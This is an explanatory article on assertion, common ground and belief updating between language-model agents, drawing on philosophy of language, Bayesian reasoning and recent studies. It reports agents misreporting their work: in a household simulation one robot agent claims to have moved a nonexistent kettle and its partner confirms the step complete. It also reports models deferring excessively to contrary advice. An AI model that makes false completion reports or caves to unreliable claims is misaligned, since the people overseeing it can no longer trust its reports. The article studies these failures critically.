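# How one language model agent's claims shift another's beliefs: assertion and common ground in dialogue between AI agents

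## What do assertion, belief and common ground mean for two language models?

A language model is a program that reads text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A language model agent is a language model running in a loop with software that gives it observations, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results as more text. Developers often set several agents to work on one task, and the agents coordinate largely by sending one another messages in ordinary language. An agent that receives a factual report has to decide whether to rely on it and what the sender will now expect it to know. Philosophers and psychologists studied the same situation in human conversation long before language models existed, and the usual terms for it (assertion, common ground, grounding) come from their work.

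Consider two household robots whose job is to fetch an apple. Each has a language model that chooses its words and actions. Robot A searches the kitchen and robot B the bedroom, and neither can see into the other's room. Robot A sends the message "the apple is on the kitchen table".

### Assertion and acceptance

An assertion is a statement that presents something as true and proposes that the listener accept it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave this idea its standard form. Before A's message the robots have several possibilities open: the apple may be in the kitchen, in the bedroom or out in the hall. Stalnaker, in *Assertion Revisited*, treats an assertion as a proposal to exclude, from the possibilities compatible with the context, those in which the asserted proposition is false. Write C for the set of open possibilities and p for the proposition that the apple is on the kitchen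 table. If B goes along with the message, the new set is

C′ = { w in C : p is true in w }.

B can also reject the proposal. If B answers that it has just seen the apple under the bed, p does not become common ground, and the two can take for granted only that A said it.

Common ground is what each speaker assumes both accept for the purposes of the conversation, and assumes that the other assumes this too. Two parties can share information without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty will be in town tomorrow. If she tells Fred and Barney in separate emails, both know it but neither knows that the other does. If she emails them jointly, it becomes common ground between them. Similarly, if the robots' owner told each robot about the apple in a private note, both would have the information, but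 B still could not write "I'll get it from there" and count on A to follow.

In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which is broader than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, temporarily ignoring the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is believing it, but people also accept things for the sake of an argument or to keep a conversation moving. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but since the drink is beside the point, he may let the mistake pass. They can still talk about the right man, even though Bob thinks the description is false. Robot B could likewise accept "the apple beside the red mug" when its own stored photograph shows an orange mug. B's outward behavior would look the same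 whether it believed the description or only accepted it, and much of the dispute over whether models revise their beliefs comes from the difficulty of telling which is happening.

Stalnaker then defines common ground as common belief about what everyone accepts. For the two robots and p, the definition runs:

- A accepts p, and B accepts p;
- A and B each believe that both accept p;
- A and B each believe that both believe that both accept p;

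and so on without end. Acceptance appears at the bottom of every line, and everything stacked on top of it is belief. Speakers can build a conversation on something they know to be false, but each must really have the information that the other is going along with it. Even a liar, Stalnaker remarks, has to believe that the information needed to interpret the lie will be common ground.

Nobody could check such a list level by level. According to the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four levels contain 30 propositions for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and over 11,000 for a group of ten. The robots have a further problem, because A can find out whether B accepted p only through another message, and then B needs to know whether that message arrived.

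The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection is weaker than it seems, because it assumes that the parties must verify the propositions one after another. A short rule ("everyone believes it at level n, for every n") can stand for the whole series. It is still doubtful whether a finite creature can have infinitely many distinct beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis avoided that difficulty in 1969 by starting from a shared situation. Everyone has reason to believe that the situation obtains, and the situation indicates to everyone both that everyone has reason to believe this and that p. A task log that both robots read, and that both sets of instructions describe as shared, would come close to meeting these conditions. But the conditions give the robots only reasons to believe, and an agent can fail to form a belief that it has reason to form.

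In practice each party works from its own estimate of the common ground, and the estimates can differ. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things. Suppose B's map of the house attaches the label "kitchen table" to a folding table in the hall. B replies "understood" and A treats p as settled, but the two robots have accepted different propositions. Neither has any sign of the mismatch until B returns from the hall without an apple.

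### Grounding: when to stop checking

In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the exchange by which speakers establish that a listener has understood something well enough to build on. (The word has other uses in AI, such as tying words to perception. David Traum distinguishes them in his introduction to the ESSLLI workshop booklet *Conversational Grounding in the Era of LLMs* (2024).) A contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it. Until the second phase is over, the speaker has only uttered some words. The listener may not have noticed the utterance, may have noticed it without hearing it correctly, or may have heard it without grasping what the speaker meant.

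Clark and Brennan list three common kinds of positive evidence that a listener has understood. One is an acknowledgment such as "uh huh". Another is a relevant next turn. An answer that fits the question shows that the listener took it as a question, and roughly which one. The most basic is continued attention, such as a steady gaze. If every acknowledgment needed its own acknowledgment, two people would never get past the first sentence. A relevant next turn lets the process end because it shows understanding while moving the conversation on, so it needs no further confirmation. Both parties stop seeking evidence once they believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

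The criterion depends on the purpose of the conversation. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the telephone number back word for word more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would have made the call useless. If the house has only one table, B can set off for the kitchen right away, but if it has two, B would do better to ask "the one under the window?" before leaving. People use alternative descriptions like this to check a reference.

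The two theories use "acceptance" in different senses that are easy to confuse. For Clark and Brennan, B accepts A's utterance by showing that it has understood it, while for Stalnaker, B accepts the proposition by treating it as true. If robot B replies "I looked there an hour ago and the table was empty", it shows that it has understood A's utterance but does not accept the proposition as true. If it replies "okay", it may be accepting in either sense.

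People in one room can watch each other's eyes and hear hesitation. Two agents exchanging text can do neither. They are more like people typing to each other from separate terminals, who can reread earlier messages but cannot see whether anyone is paying attention. A has only B's words and, where A can observe them, B's actions. If B turns towards the kitchen, that is better evidence that B has understood than a reply of "understood". Traum notes that some researchers treat common ground as a matter of degree for this reason, with more or less evidence behind each item. Anyone scoring common ground between two agents has to decide which evidence counts.

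### What the listening model receives

Robot B "hears" A's sentence when the program around B adds it to B's context, the text from which the model computes its next output. Chat models read this context as a series of turns, each labeled with a role. The roles are typically system for standing instructions, user for whoever is making requests, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for the results of its actions. The common formats have no separate label for a colleague, so A's sentence appears under the assistant label in A's own transcript but usually under the user or tool label in B's, depending on how the developer connected the two. B's context can therefore present the sentence as a statement from the person B works for or as a tool result.

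The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change when the message arrives. Whatever B "learns" about the apple is in the added text and in what the model computes from it. If the software later removes that sentence from B's context, B no longer has the claim unless it has copied it into a note or a later message.

Each robot also has its own transcript. A's contains the camera readings from the kitchen, while B's contains one sentence about them. Stalnaker's picture of conversation relies on speech normally being a manifest event, one that everyone present recognises as it happens. A power cut is manifest in this way to two people in the same room, but a message between agents may not be. A's transcript shows that A sent the message, but unless the software returns a receipt, it doesn't show that B's transcript contains it. A program that summarises, delays or drops messages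 can make the two transcripts differ without either agent being able to notice.

So asking what "the model" believes can mislead when both robots run on the same weights. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context. For each case they gave two models, they sampled several passages of reasoning and asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which passage the model had in its context, even though all the passages concerned the same facts. The contexts of robots A and B differ much more than those passages did, because the robots have seen different rooms.

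### Four measures of belief

For a model, "belief" is a working label for what the model treats as true, and it needs to be tied to a measure. Researchers use four measures. Suppose B has read A's message and an experimenter applies all four to B. The results in the right-hand column are invented to show how much they can differ.

| Measure | How a researcher obtains it | Robot B after the message |
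|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Ask the model and read its reply | "On the kitchen table" |
| Answer probability | Read off the probability the model gives each possible answer | Kitchen 0.55, bedroom 0.40, hall 0.05 |
| Action | Watch what the agent does | Goes on searching the bedroom |
| Internal representation | Train a classifier on the model's internal state | Kitchen 0.8, bedroom 0.2 |

A model's stated answer doesn't show how close it was to giving a different one. The model may also have accepted its partner's claim for the sake of the conversation, in Stalnaker's sense, without believing it. The probability of an answer is a finer measure, but it describes the model's next words, and it can be high because the last message contained that answer. (When a model writes "I am 70% sure", that is still a stated answer, even though it includes a number.) B's action depends on its goals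 as well as its beliefs. For example, B may have instructions to finish one room before entering another.

The fourth measure requires some background on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final version of the vector. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the vector is a list of 2,880 numbers.

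A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from these vectors. The researcher would run B through many searches in which the apple's location is known, record the vectors, train the classifier to predict the location, and test it on new searches. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the vectors contain information about the location, but not that the model uses it.

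Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared several of these measures in a single agent. They had gpt-oss-20b walk through a small text-drawn maze in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Just before the model began reasoning about a move, probes could detect whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on situations outside the probes' training data. The model still often chose poor moves. In three cases they examined closely, it had chosen to walk in a direction that, when asked, it correctly reported was blocked by a wall. These cases illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

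Okcu and colleagues defined the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best action, given the belief that the probes read out, minus the expected value of the action the agent took. Suppose searching the right room is worth 1 and searching the wrong room is worth 0. Robot B's internal reading is 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.2 for the bedroom, so going to the kitchen is worth 0.8 and staying in the bedroom is worth 0.2. B stays in the bedroom, which gives a gap of 0.6. In the maze, the values came from a second model fitted to the agent's own choices, and the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to the belief that the probes read out, even though that belief became vaguer. An experimenter who looked only at the actions could easily have concluded that the agent had a better picture of the maze.

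The same experiments show why a successful probe does not establish what drives behaviour. A classifier could use the vectors at the end of the model's reasoning to predict fairly well how decided the model was about its next move. But when the researchers pushed those vectors in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as after a random push of equal size. They note that other edits might work.

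The word "belief" still has a meaning for models. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to sixteen prompts, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. The cases concerned kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the number ranked held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required more confidence before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet than when it gave the same choice as a threshold. So for a strong model on a one-off, yes-or-no question, the stated probability is a fair guide to what the model will decide. The tests did not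 cover an agent acting over many steps while a partner keeps sending it reports.

We can compare Robot B's words with where it goes, but that check is largely unavailable for two agents that only talk. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a purely conversational model has no strong distinction between acting and communicating, and that when it asserts one thing and later the opposite, it is not obvious which statement should count as its belief.

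## How far should a partner's claim move a belief, and how far does it?

Suppose the two robots have ruled out the hall, so the apple is in either the bedroom or the kitchen. Robot B is 70% sure it is in the bedroom. Robot A then writes that the apple is on the kitchen table, and B knows A's reports are right 80% of the time. B could accept the claim for the sake of the conversation without changing its own estimate. But if B wants its estimate to be as accurate as possible, probability theory determines how far it should move.

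### The standard for one claim

Write H for "the apple is in the bedroom". Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds on H after the claim = odds on H before × P(A says "kitchen" if H is true) / P(A says "kitchen" if H is false)

B's odds before the claim are 7:3. If H is true, A says "kitchen" only by mistake, which happens 20% of the time. If H is false, A says it 80% of the time. So the new odds are

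(7 × 0.2) : (3 × 0.8) = 1.4 : 2.4 = 7 : 12,

and B's belief in H falls to 7/19, or about 37%. B should now say "kitchen", and it should expect to be wrong in more than a third of such cases. A good update can therefore end in a wrong answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge updates for this reason by the support available when the model answers, since the model has no access to the correct answer.

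If A had said "bedroom", the odds would have risen to 28:3, or about 90%. Disagreement lowers B's confidence by 33 percentage points and agreement raises it by 20, although A is equally reliable in both cases. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the two changes are the same size, ln 4, or about 1.39. An experimenter who compares changes in percentage points will therefore find that even an ideal listener reacts more strongly to disagreement, if the listener starts out more than 50% sure.

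The same calculation gives a rule for switching. Let p be the listener's confidence in its own answer and r the partner's reliability. After the partner disagrees, the odds on the listener's answer are p(1 − r) : (1 − p)r. The term pr cancels when the two sides are compared, so the odds fall below even, and the listener should switch, exactly when r is greater than p. If A were right only 60% of the time, B should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 70% to 61%.

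This rule assumes that B's 70% accurately measures how often B is right in such cases. It also assumes that A's errors are independent of B's, meaning that A is right 80% of the time whichever room the apple is in and whatever led B to its own view. The calculation fails if both robots relied on the same mislabeled photograph.

B also has to know how reliable A is, though for a single claim an average estimate is enough. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be a good reporter (right 95% of the time) or a poor one (right 65% of the time). The average is 80%, and B's belief in H again falls to 37%. The claim is also evidence about A. Since B thought the bedroom more likely, hearing "kitchen" should lower B's probability that A is the good reporter from 50% to 42%, and A's later claims should then move B's beliefs less.

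With more than two options, comparing r with p can give the wrong result. Suppose B assigns a probability of 50% to its own answer, 40% to A's and 5% to each of two others. A is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. A's reliability is lower than B's confidence, but B should still switch, because the weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for its own answer and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A's.

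Finally, the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and ignores the possibility of checking. If the kitchen is next door, B can go and look. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this wider decision, where how much an agent should rely on its partner depends on both the partner's record and how much work lies ahead. An agent can notice that its partner is unreliable and still respond badly, for instance by running tests that duplicate what it could learn from ordinary collaboration.

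The rule has some rough support in older, small models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCAT*, scored exchanges between debating agents by the partner's confidence if the two disagreed, and by zero if they agreed. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score predicted fairly well which exchanges turned a wrong answer into a right one (an AUC of 0.74 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Part of that success comes from scoring agreement as zero, since an agent with a wrong answer is unlikely to get the right one from a partner who agrees with it. The score also leaves out the listener's own confidence, which is half of the rule.

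### How models respond to advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared models with this standard directly. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They took its confidence from its answer probabilities, rescaled to match how often it was right. A second message then gave another language model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%, and its answer. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree or disagree, or hide its answer.

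A language model has access to its first answer only if that answer is in its context. In the answer-shown condition, the model could see its first answer. In the answer-hidden condition, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx", so the model had to judge the question afresh, but the researchers still had a record of its first choice and confidence. Nobody can erase a person's memory of an answer like this. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of the advice from the effect of having already committed to an answer.

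With the answer hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been, so the procedure itself did little to distort it. Opposing advice then moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far. Other models showed a similar pattern:

| Model | Move after opposing advice (ideal = 1) | Move after supporting advice (ideal = 1) | Switch rate after opposing advice, own answer hidden | Switch rate, own answer shown |
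|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 88% | 84% |
| o1-preview | no probabilities available | no probabilities available | 82% | 36% |

The ratios are averages over many questions, so they can't hold for every one. In the robots' case, the ideal drop is 33 points, and 2.58 times that is about 85, but B can lose at most 70. Ratios also become very large when the ideal move is small. The average gap is easier to interpret. After opposing advice with the answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low on average, and after supporting advice it was only 0.05 too high.

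A model should switch to an adviser's answer when its own confidence is below the adviser's stated accuracy, which was 50%, 60% or 70% in tests by Kumaran and colleagues. With the answer hidden, Gemma usually switched up to a confidence of 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than guessing, but Gemma switched as readily as an ideal observer would for an adviser who is right 77% of the time.

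Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect, raising its confidence by about 0.21 and cutting the switch rate after opposing advice from 85% to 39%. When the advice was blank or supportive, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Copying its earlier text does not seem to explain this, because when the researchers planted wrong answers to a trivial question (which of two numbers is even), the model dropped them about three-quarters of the time. The effect depended on the context presenting the answer as Gemma's own. When the visible first answer was attributed to a different language model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden (33% versus 31% of the time).

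In an ordinary dialogue, an agent's earlier answers stay in its transcript, so both biases operate at once and partly cancel. When the models could see their earlier answer and the advice opposed it, Gemma 3 12B was overconfident by 0.09, Gemma 3 27B was almost exactly right, and GPT-4o was underconfident by 0.25. An agent that looks well calibrated here may be making two large errors in opposite directions. If so, software that drops its earlier answer to shorten the transcript would make it much easier to sway.

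The cause of the overreaction is less clear. Economists often describe imperfect updating with a model by David Grether, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used to make language models imitate human decision-makers. For a two-way question it reads

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

where the likelihood ratio is the fraction in Bayes' rule above. Bayes' rule is the case in which α and β are both 1. A β above 1 is over-inference, and an α below 1 is neglect of what the listener already knew. If robot B had β = 2, its belief in the bedroom would fall to 13% instead of 37%, and with α = 0.5 it would fall to 28%. But neither error explains why Gemma gave way to a coin-flipping adviser. The likelihood ratio there is 1, which stays 1 under any power, and no positive α can push odds that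 favor H below even. It seems that Gemma either did not take the stated accuracy at face value or reacted to the contradiction itself. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, though they note that simple deference would not explain why supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The four more recent frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested also took stated reliability into account. They adopted false claims more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

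How badly models update depends on the setting. Cheng and colleagues gave models testimony from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Large models given no instructions on how to update produced answers that correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones in cases where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. Smaller models did worse. Another model rated the strength of each piece of testimony, and human raters largely agreed with it, but such ratings are a looser standard than a stated percentage. The models judging guilt were weighing evidence in a case they had not yet decided, whereas Gemma was told that its own answer was wrong.

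### Evidence heard second-hand

A partner often passes on a piece of evidence and leaves the conclusion to the listener. In that case the listener has to allow for two uncertainties: whether the evidence is true, and what it would show if it were. Wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, while news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Suppose that such a festival has an 80% chance of being on if it did not rain and a 20% chance if it did. Knowing about the festival for certain shifts the odds against rain by a factor of 4. Hearing about it from someone who is right 80% of the time shifts them by

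(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.68 / 0.32,

or about 2.1. Second-hand evidence should move the listener less, but in the same direction, unless the speaker is wrong more often than right.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same sentence with two different introductions, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that". With the first, the models' stated probabilities moved 16 to 29 points in the expected direction across 15 model configurations. With the second, they moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15. We don't know how large this difference should be, because the dataset records whether each sentence makes the conclusion more or less likely, but not by how much.

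Sentences also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often when "someone" had said them than when they were stated as fact, which is harder to defend. The share rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for the small open model OLMo-2 7B. Most of gpt-6.1-sol's discount applied to unfavorable evidence, which lowered the probability by 24.7 points when stated as fact and by 16.5 when reported. This looks like the reverse of Gemma's overreaction to disagreement, but Jhang's anonymous speaker had no stated accuracy and did not contradict an answer the model had given.

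### Updating over many rounds

When independent pieces of evidence arrive in sequence, Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each one, regardless of order. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used this to check how three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) updated their beliefs during a game. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent of one of two types, which differed in how often they played each action. If one type plays a given action 80% of the time and the other type plays it 20% of the time, seeing that action once should move the log-odds between the types by ln 4, the same amount as one claim from robot A.

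The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking the models to state them and by training probes to predict the opponent's type from the models' internal states. They then correlated the change in log-odds at each step with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed the rule much more closely than the verbal ones. Both got worse as the game went on, but the internal beliefs did so especially fast, and their correlation with the ideal updates fell below half its initial value by round 10. In a version of poker and in a word game about finding an impostor, the correlation fell that far by the third turn.

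A correlation can be high even if every update is too small, so Sobotka and colleagues also measured the size of the updates. In the simple game, Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later too small. The probes also picked out the opponent's first and most recent moves more easily than those in between, which suggests that the position of a piece of evidence affected how accessible it was. Because the evidence in these games was mostly actions rather than statements, the results do not directly show that a long conversation makes a model less responsive to a partner's claims, but they do suggest that testing a single update may overstate how well a model updates after many earlier ones.

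How far new evidence should move a belief can also depend on how much evidence the belief already rests on. If A has found a door open on 7 of 10 visits and then finds it closed, its estimate should fall from 70% to about 64%. If A had found it open on 700 of 1,000 visits, the estimate should hardly move. When A tells B only that the door is open 70% of the time, B doesn't learn how many visits the estimate is based on. A could state the count as well, but *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that this does not reliably work. Among nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones almost ignored a stated count and the larger ones gave it too much weight. A summary of A's records can therefore give B the same estimate as the full records would, but leave B revising that estimate too much or too little when new evidence arrives.

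### Does a speaker assert its belief or its evidence?

The discussion so far has treated A's reliability as a single number, but what B should do with a claim also depends on why A made it. Suppose both robots start out 70% sure that the apple is in the bedroom because they run on the same weights. A then glimpses something in the kitchen that is twice as likely to be there if the apple is there too. A's odds on the bedroom go from 7:3 to 7:6, so it still thinks the bedroom slightly more likely. A will say "bedroom" if it asserts what it believes, but "kitchen" if it asserts what its new evidence supports.

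If B hears "bedroom" and treats it as an independent report that is right 80% of the time, its confidence rises to 90%. Had B updated on A's actual evidence instead, its confidence would have fallen to 54%. B has counted the starting assumption twice, once as its own and once as part of A's belief. B can multiply A's claim into its own odds only if the claim reflects information that B does not already have.

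Philosophers have long debated whether people should assert only what they believe (a belief norm) or only what their evidence supports (a justification norm). The two norms differ on a puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people are often unaware of the rain, yet it sounds absurd for anyone to say it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. In unusual cases, though, a sentence of this form makes sense under a justification norm. A visitor to a glass walkway may have seen the inspection reports and still be unable to believe that the glass will hold. The reports give the visitor grounds to say "it is safe, but I don't believe it is". Under a belief norm, the visitor shouldn't say that it is safe.

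Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences in *Assertion and Belief* to find out which norm language models follow. They tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models rated Moore's sentence as more sensible than a plain contradiction but less sensible than an ordinary sentence, as people do. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. The models accepted the sentence far more often if a fictional speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet (by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned first).

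The researchers then tested the models separately as speakers and as listeners. In the speaker test, they described twelve situations and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. In the listener test, they gave the sentence and asked which situation Robin was probably in. As speakers, most models followed the belief norm. When Robin believed the opposite of what Robin's evidence showed, they expected Robin to assert the belief. The K2 models, however, fitted both norms about equally well when they reasoned.

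As listeners, many of the models judged that Robin could well have good evidence and a contrary belief, as if Robin followed the justification norm. A listener that expected others to follow the norm it followed as a speaker would conclude that nobody in Robin's position would sincerely say Moore's sentence. Zheng and colleagues counted how often a model as listener allowed for a situation in which it had ruled the sentence out as speaker. Reasoning raised this rate from 2–34% across model families to 27–58%. Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, which suggests that they were recalling facts about a famous puzzle rather than working out what a speaker would do.

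The experiment used a fictional person and one unusual kind of sentence, so it doesn't show how these models interpret a plain report from another agent. If the same mismatch occurs there, a model would send its partner its beliefs but treat the partner's replies as evidence. Two agents with the same training would then double count, as in the robots' case.

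## How can common ground between two agents be measured?

Bayes' rule describes how one listener should update its beliefs after one claim. Common ground is two agents' shared understanding of their task, and measuring it requires a record of what each has seen and heard. A simulated house makes that record easy to keep because the software controls what each robot can see.

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) used such a house to test whether conversation makes two agents' beliefs about it more alike. They put a four-legged robot and a humanoid in different rooms and gave them joint tasks, such as moving a toy pineapple and toy food to the kitchen shelves. Only the humanoid could clean things, fill them or switch them on. A language model planned each agent's actions, and each agent kept a map of the rooms, furniture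 and objects it had seen. Neither could read the other's map, but they could send each other messages.

### Overlap between two maps

Write V₀ for the set of things agent 0 has seen and V₁ for the set agent 1 has seen. Each agent also has a belief set, B₀ or B₁, which adds everything its partner has mentioned to it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define three quantities:

- observation convergence = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|, the number of things both agents have seen divided by the number that at least one has seen;
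- belief convergence = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|, the same ratio for the belief sets;
- alignment gap = belief convergence − observation convergence, the part that messages contribute.

For example, let V₀ = {kitchen, table, apple, cup} and V₁ = {kitchen, table, book}. The agents share two of the five things, so observation convergence is 2/5. If agent 0 mentions the apple, B₁ gains it, so belief convergence rises to 3/5 and the alignment gap is +1/5.

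Now agent 0 mentions a lamp that neither agent has seen. A message enlarges only the receiver's set, so the lamp enters B₁ but not B₀, and belief convergence falls to 3/6. After agent 0 has mentioned three such objects, convergence is 3/8, slightly lower than if the agents had never spoken.

This result depends on leaving an agent's own claims out of its belief set. If B₀ also included whatever agent 0 had asserted, the three unseen objects would be in both sets and belief convergence would rise to 6/8. Even under the original rule, an invented object lowers the score only until the other agent mentions it too. If agent 1 answers the first mention with "I'll look for the lamp", the lamp enters B₀ as well, and the overlap goes from 3/6 to 4/6.

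The sets also contain objects rather than claims about them, so two agents could have identical belief sets and still disagree about where every object is. For example, "The apple is on the table" and "I couldn't find the apple" both add the apple to the listener's set.

### Fewer collisions, fewer finished tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared silent agents with agents that could talk. In one arrangement, sending a message took up a turn that the agent could have used to act. In another, messages were free and went out alongside an action. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

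| | Silent | Messages cost a turn | Messages free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| Action conflicts | 94% | 1.5% | 22% |
| Messages per task | 0 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Observation convergence | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Belief convergence | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Alignment gap | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Alignment gap without unseen objects | 0 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

An action conflict occurs when two agents choosing their next action at the same moment pick the same action on the same target. Across three models, dialogue that used up a turn reduced these conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points but also lowered the success rate by 5 to 37 points. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models would do.

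The negative alignment gaps come from mentions of things that neither agent had seen. When sending a message used up a turn, these made up 66% of all mentions. Another 22% were of things both agents had seen, and only 12% told the receiver about something that the sender alone had seen. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür excluded the objects neither agent had seen, the gap became positive. It could not have been negative, because a mention of something the sender has seen can only add to the overlap. The gap's size is more informative than its sign, since it shows that the agents passed on a fair amount of what they had seen.

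Some of the unseen objects were real. A plan can name an object that the agents still have to find, and the count may contain errors. In the pineapple task, the robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a kitchen counter, and asked the humanoid to put the toy food beside it. The software classed two of the four things in this message as seen by neither agent. Only one of those two could have been the toy food, so at least one was the pineapple, the counter or the kitchen, which the robot should have seen if its report was true. The software took each agent's map from the latest snapshot before the message, so a map may have been slightly out of date. The pair completed the whole task, while the silent pair completed a third of it.

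Another conversation went much worse. Part of the task was to move an electric kettle to the entryway, but the simulation never contained a kettle. The robot announced at the first step that it had moved the kettle. Although the humanoid had just failed to find one, it confirmed that this part of the task was complete. When the robot then wrote that it did not know where the kettle was, the humanoid corrected it, and the robot replied "Got it". Much later, the humanoid reported putting the kettle on a dining room chair. The talking pair completed none of the task, whereas the silent pair had completed 83% of it.

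The kettle's move to the entryway may well have been common ground by Stalnaker's definition, since common ground can be false. Agreement between two agents and the accuracy of what they agree on therefore need separate measures. The belief sets also missed most of this exchange, because the software recognized objects only by their code names, such as "toy_pineapple_0", and these agents wrote "electric kettle". When a second language model reread 60 messages from other tasks, it found 3.3 times as many mentions as the software had. Most of the additional mentions were again of things neither agent had seen. The software had caught only about 15% of the mentions in free messages.

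Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that unseen objects explain why dialogue lowered success. The table only partly supports this. Free messages worsened the alignment gap less than costly ones did, yet agents with free messages completed fewer tasks. The researchers also didn't test whether success recovered when unseen objects were removed from live conversations. A more direct cause appears in several logs, where one agent claimed that a step was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped working. Silent agents received no such claims, so they kept working.

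High overlap is also a doubtful goal. The silent agents had the highest observation convergence because both had seen most of the house. Two agents that split the house between them and reported only what mattered would score much lower but might work faster.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measured whether agents told their partners about things the partners hadn't seen. They took the share of mentioned things that were new to the receiver and subtracted the share of new things among everything the sender had seen. In the example above, two of the four things agent 0 has seen (the apple and the cup) are new to agent 1. If agent 0 picked things to mention at random, half would be new and the score would be zero. The agents scored −0.085 when sending a message used up a turn and −0.232 when it didn't. So they favored things their partners had already seen, especially when messages didn't use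 up a turn and they kept sending nearly identical status updates. A negative score is not always a fault, since agents dividing up work have to refer to things they both know. Plans scored −0.155 when messages used up a turn, while status reports scored about zero.

### Inferring common ground from what people do

In the household study, an agent's belief set never shrinks, and the agent cannot reject a claim. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer record, though of people rather than AI agents. In groups of four, three "directors" each saw a different side view of a structure made of large Lego blocks. They had to guide a "builder", the only one allowed to touch the blocks, to build a structure that fitted all three views. The researchers transcribed the participants' speech and recorded their gestures and each block move.

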